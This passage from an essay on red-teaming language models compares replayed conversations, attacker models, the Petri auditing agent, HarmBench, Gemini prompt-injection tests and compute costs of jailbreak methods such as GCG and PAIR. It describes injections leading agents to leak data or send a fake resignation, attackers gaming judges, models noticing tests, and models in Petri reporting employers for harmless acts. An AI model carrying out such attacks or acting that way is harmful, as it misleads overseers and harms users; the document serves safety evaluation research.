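The results of Williams and colleagues support part of this objection. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common between releases. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before did so in seven, about as many as guessing would. Those prompts came from real users, so I expect text from a gradient search to be an even worse guide to ordinary use. But 13 cases is a small sample, and for GPT-5.4, assuming that no rate would change worked about as well overall as replaying conversations.

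Unusual inputs may also reveal to the model that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real or replayed conversations.

Replaying conversations can't replace the search for rare failures, though. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 responses, 30 times the rate in the one-in-a-million example. In their largest error, the actual rate was 21 times higher than predicted. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and other checks.

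An odd input still reveals a weakness, and some people will look for it on purpose. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs which are extremely rare in training can become much more common in use, especially when an adversary chooses them. The tag that triggers Fault A was one such input. The rewording experiment also suggests that a request that looks safe in one wording may be much riskier in another that an ordinary user could choose.

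So the two sides are partly answering different questions. One successful input is enough to show that somebody can make the model fail. To estimate how often ordinary users will see the failure, a tester also needs to know how likely they are to send such inputs, which is the *p*(*x*) in importance sampling. Wu and Hilton could calculate *p*(*x*) because they defined the input distribution themselves, but nobody has an exact formula for what real users will type.

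## Attacks written by language models, compared with search

An attacker model is a language model that writes tests for another model. It works with the meaning of a test, while gradient and random search adjust the test as a string of tokens. The attacker starts with a description of the behaviour to look for and writes a test. The target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a failure. The attacker then uses the reply and the verdict to write its next version. Code-reasoning agents look for bugs in much the same way.

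The reply often contains more information than the verdict. Suppose a tester is checking whether an AI assistant for the invoice service keeps each customer's invoices private. If the assistant refuses a request, the verdict is only "no failure". But the reply may include the rule the assistant applied, so the attacker can test a different rule next.

Revising can therefore work much better than repeating. In a hypothetical case where ten independent tries each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If each revision instead adds five percentage points, so that the tenth try has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one success is 97%. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. With the same number of queries to the target, an attacker that revised its attempts succeeded on more tasks than one that made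 independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

Glazunov and Brand had recommended making many independent attempts to find bugs in code. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in each of those attempts the model could already run the program and adjust.

### From single questions to staged situations

The simplest attacker model needs only a short instruction. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write 500,000 questions to start a conversation, then put them to a DeepMind chatbot. A classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Since the questions were fluent and mostly harmless, they exposed failures that an ordinary user might run into.

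The researchers then used these failures to make harder tests. In one version, they gave the attacking model earlier successful attacks as examples. In another, they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it drew an offensive reply. The strongest attacker drew one more than 40% of the time.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) presents a method that looks for tests that are varied as well as successful. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the method stores tests in a grid, with risk categories along one side and styles of attack along the other. At each step, the method takes a stored test, picks a cell, and has a language model rewrite the test to fit that cell. A filter discards rewrites that are too similar to the original. A judge compares the result with the cell's current test and keeps the better one.

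A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps inputs that reach new code, but its coverage map comes from the program, whereas people choose the categories in the grid. If they leave out a kind of failure, a full grid will not show that it is missing.

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to look for varied prompts. Li's *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes a method in which each round of training pushes the attacker towards prompts that earlier rounds missed. The method reached a 100% success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, so researchers can no longer use that benchmark to tell whether a newer attacker is better.

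The non-profit lab Transluce trains similar agents to find behaviours too rare for ordinary testing. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the agents write realistic prompts, and the lab uses the results to calculate a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows a behaviour. The figure is only a lower bound because a better attacker might find more.

Several developers also use attacker models to test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in its Atlas browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

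In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained the agent against these attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. The announcement doesn't show that the attacker would beat people who had the same information, because it gives no success rates and outside testers cannot see the agent's reasoning.

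Auditing agents go further and simulate a whole situation. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate, and an auditor model then plays the users, invents tools, and makes up the results those tools return. It can also roll a conversation back and try a different continuation, much as Marchand's fuzzer returned to a snapshot partway through a connection. A judge model scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

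In a pilot test, Petri ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. When playing agents inside fictional companies, some models reported their employers for explicitly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. A search that only changes the words of a prompt would probably have missed this behavior.

### Where attacker models fall short

Attacker models tend to repeat attacks that work. In the test by Perez and colleagues, 78% of the questions from the strongest attacker contained the same word. With a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the questions stayed more varied but caused fewer failures. Wallace and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained an attacker against a single target, and solved it by using many targets with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker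 had learned to adapt its attacks to each target.

An attacker model can also be too weak for its target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on social science questions also tended to succeed more often, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion. Anthropic acknowledges that using current models as auditors limits what Petri can find.

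Some models may refuse to write attacks, which can make the target look safer than it is. If an attacker refuses 40% of its tasks and succeeds on half of the others, the recorded success rate is 30% rather than 50%. For several experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

Finally, an attacker may learn to satisfy the judge without causing a real failure. It may change parts of the test that an outsider could not control, or give the target forbidden content and ask it only to change the form, so the answer contains nothing new. Wallace and colleagues automatically reject both kinds of attack and give the attacker no reward for them.

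The choice of judge can determine who wins, even when the judge's rules are sensible. In a tournament described in *RedTWIZ* (2025), an automatic analysis tool accounted for most of the accepted attacks, while human annotators awarded no points against one model. The tool and the annotators may have been looking for different kinds of failure, but a ranking based on the tool would be weak evidence of what people would have accepted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that some reported progress may come from exploiting judges' mistakes, since attacks do not consistently make answers more harmful.

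Another problem for auditing agents is that the target may notice the test. Anthropic later added an option to Petri that runs tests with the target's real instructions and surrounding software. It also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other developers would have more reason to trust the results.

### HarmBench and the first broad comparison

By early 2024, researchers had published many automated attacks, but they had tested them in at least nine different ways. The answer length a test allowed could alone change the reported success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared 18 methods on 33 models using the same harmful requests. The methods included gradient searches, attacker models and jailbreaks written by people.

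Every model was weak against at least one method, though each method also did badly against at least one model. The gradient search GCG was the most effective against the more robust models, but it took 20 minutes to produce one test for a model with 7 billion weights. GCG also needs access to the target model's weights, while many of the attacker models need only its answers. The comparison therefore shows what each method could achieve, but not which one finds more failures for the same effort.

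Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to resist GCG. GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against two versions of Llama 2, which had been among the most robust models. The training helped less against attacker models, whose tests look quite different from GCG's.

### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on an agent that reads a user's email or calendar. An attack succeeded if the agent sent the user's private information to the attacker. The oracle was simple, because a program could check whether the agent had made the forbidden call with the right data.

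The tests used Gemini 2.0 without any defences in twelve scenarios, which differed in the private information, the tool and the format of the text. TAP and Actor-Critic use language models to write and revise the injected text. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise the probability of the forbidden action. The table gives averages over the twelve scenarios for the best text that each method found.

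| Method | Feedback | Average success | Median queries to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | answers only | 88% | 3,240 |
| Actor-Critic | output probabilities | 55% | 5,265 |
| Beam Search | output probabilities | 71% | about 31,300 |

TAP had the least access and still did best in ten of the twelve scenarios. More access did not help Actor-Critic much, because its score predicted success poorly. The score could be high even when the first few tokens of the forbidden call were unlikely, and it penalised harmless differences in punctuation. The query count favours the two language-model methods because it leaves out the computation used by the models that write the attacks. Shi and colleagues also dropped GCG after early tests in which Beam Search was more efficient, so the results provide little evidence about gradient search.

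Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. To get enough examples, Google used a language model to rewrite successful attacks from all three methods into thousands of new ones. Shi and colleagues reran the three methods against Gemini 2.5 on two scenarios.

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
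| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The training nearly eliminated the random-token attacks but left TAP almost as effective as before in the calendar scenario. Beam Search failed even in that scenario, although the calendar tool was not in the training data. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more responsive to attacks in ordinary language, which offset part of the benefit of training.

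A test with old attacks would have hidden this, because the success rate of 1,799 prompts that the team had developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. Attackers would also try new prompts, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found more generally that adaptive attacks get past many published defences that had looked strong.

The best method also depended on the defence. When Shi and colleagues adapted the attacks to eight different defences on Gemini 2.0, TAP did best against four, and Actor-Critic and Beam Search did best against two each. When another model reworded the retrieved text first, for example, Beam Search succeeded 5% of the time and TAP 95%. Rewording removes the exact random tokens that Beam Search relies on, but it can preserve the persuasive message that TAP writes.

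### Putting the cost on one scale

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks on language models, points out that researchers often compare attacks that were given different budgets. One paper may measure the budget in queries and another in time, and a single step of gradient search can need far more computation than one query.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead counted the arithmetic operations that the target, the attacker and the judge used. They compared GCG with PAIR, in which a language model revises a request, and with a set of fixed ways of disguising a request, which needs neither gradients nor an attacker model. The table gives the success rate after at most ten steps. The number in brackets is the average computation, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half the requests.

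| Target | GCG | PAIR | Fixed disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 99% (20) | 99% (16) | 99% (8) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 73% (400) | 97% (39) | 94% (23) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 36% (not reached) | 98% (31) | 86% (21) |
| The same model after extra safety training | 67% (189) | 75% (45) | 83% (25) |

On the larger Qwen2.5 model, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR, and the fixed disguises needed even less than PAIR. The targets were all small open models, so this does not show that the disguises would work on the best current models. They almost never worked in the tests on Anthropic's recent models.

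GCG needed about 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, but most of that increase comes from running a bigger model. The largest model has roughly 15 times as many weights, so each run takes roughly 15 times as much computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues interpret the increase as strong protection against gradient attacks, but the drop in success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model was harder to attack.

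The last two rows show, less expectedly, that extra safety training made PAIR less successful and GCG more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language, which look very different from GCG's strings of tokens. The comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and a small language model judged all the answers.

Gradient searches also often run for many more than ten steps, so the results are good evidence about what a tester can find with little computation, but not about what GCG could find with much more. A tester can also spread the computation of a gradient search over several targets by reusing the texts it finds. Texts that Ehghaghi and colleagues developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, without any access to that model's weights. Running more steps on the small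 model soon stopped helping.

### Comparisons with people

Shi and colleagues found their first successful attacks on Gemini by hand, but there were too many new versions for people to test. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that seven experts charged about $20,000 for 144 hours of work on prompt injections. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, at a cost of about $52 per success. Some of these successes may have been small variations on the same idea.

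Automated attacks can be much cheaper. Shi and colleagues estimate that creating a highly successful attack text against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10. But that model had no defences, and the experts faced different models and tasks, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

In the most direct recent comparison, Wallace and colleagues had language models write new attacks for scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge in which people had written the attacks. With one attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people. It did better when it could query the target and revise its attacks. GPT-Red, an attacker trained for this work, succeeded in far more scenarios than either the people or GPT-5.5.

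The two sides had very unequal resources. GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models, and the attacker sometimes saw a full record of how the target had responded. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

They then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model resisted all the human attacks from the challenge, and GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4%. Neither result shows how well the model would resist a new attacker that adapted to it, because the human attacks were old and GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red.

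People and attacker models also choose different tests. In the 2022 experiment, one of the trained attackers matched paid human testers on difficulty and variety. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the trained attackers and 2.3% for the simplest attacker. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other.

People can also work with an attacker model. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a study of eleven people using a tool that suggested new versions of their prompts, written from the viewpoint of different characters. Participants who edited the suggestions more had more success, and those who invented more characters had less. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that editing is a better use of time than inventing characters.

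### Which lessons from software recur

Some patterns from software testing recur with AI models. In this table, "measured" means an experiment on AI models tested the point, and "argued" means the parallel is based on reasoning.

| Pattern in software | In AI models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods find partly different failures | recurs | measured |
| Combining methods finds more | recurs when each method has its own budget | measured |
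| Combining methods finds more for the same total budget | may recur | argued |
| The oracle limits what a search can find | recurs, with a less reliable oracle | measured |
| Brute-force tries are far cheaper than reasoning | does not recur in the published comparisons | measured |
| A repair usually affects only the fault it addresses | does not recur | measured |
| Brute force finds failures that nobody suspected | mostly does not recur | argued |

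The Gemini tests give the clearest figures on combining methods. TAP alone averaged 88% over the twelve scenarios. Taking the best of the three methods in each scenario raises the average to 94%, but nearly all of the gain comes from one scenario, in which TAP reached 12% and Beam Search 86%. A second method added little in the others. Running all three methods also took more effort than running TAP alone, and TAP might have done better with that extra effort.

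Nobody has overlap figures for attacks on AI models equivalent to the V8 ones, which counted distinct vulnerabilities. A software bug has a location in the code and usually a fix, so developers can often tell whether two crashes have the same cause. If two different messages make an agent leak a passport number, there is no comparable way to decide whether they expose one weakness or two. Success rates don't settle this, because they measure how often an attack works and don't count the different problems it has found.

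The compute comparison reverses because language models take much more compute to run than most programs, and testing even a random change requires running the target. An attacker model therefore adds relatively little compute to each try, so its tries only have to be somewhat better to make up for it. This advantage shrinks for very small targets, and GCG used only about 30% more compute than PAIR on the smallest model in the table above.

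Fuzzers can find bugs that nobody suspected because sanitizers detect errors without needing a specific target. Gradient search does need a target, and an attacker model is usually given one. Auditing agents such as Petri are closer to open-ended search, since a researcher can describe a situation without predicting what will go wrong in it. But the judge model still has to flag the unexpected behaviour as a failure, and a person has to read the transcript to decide whether it is one.
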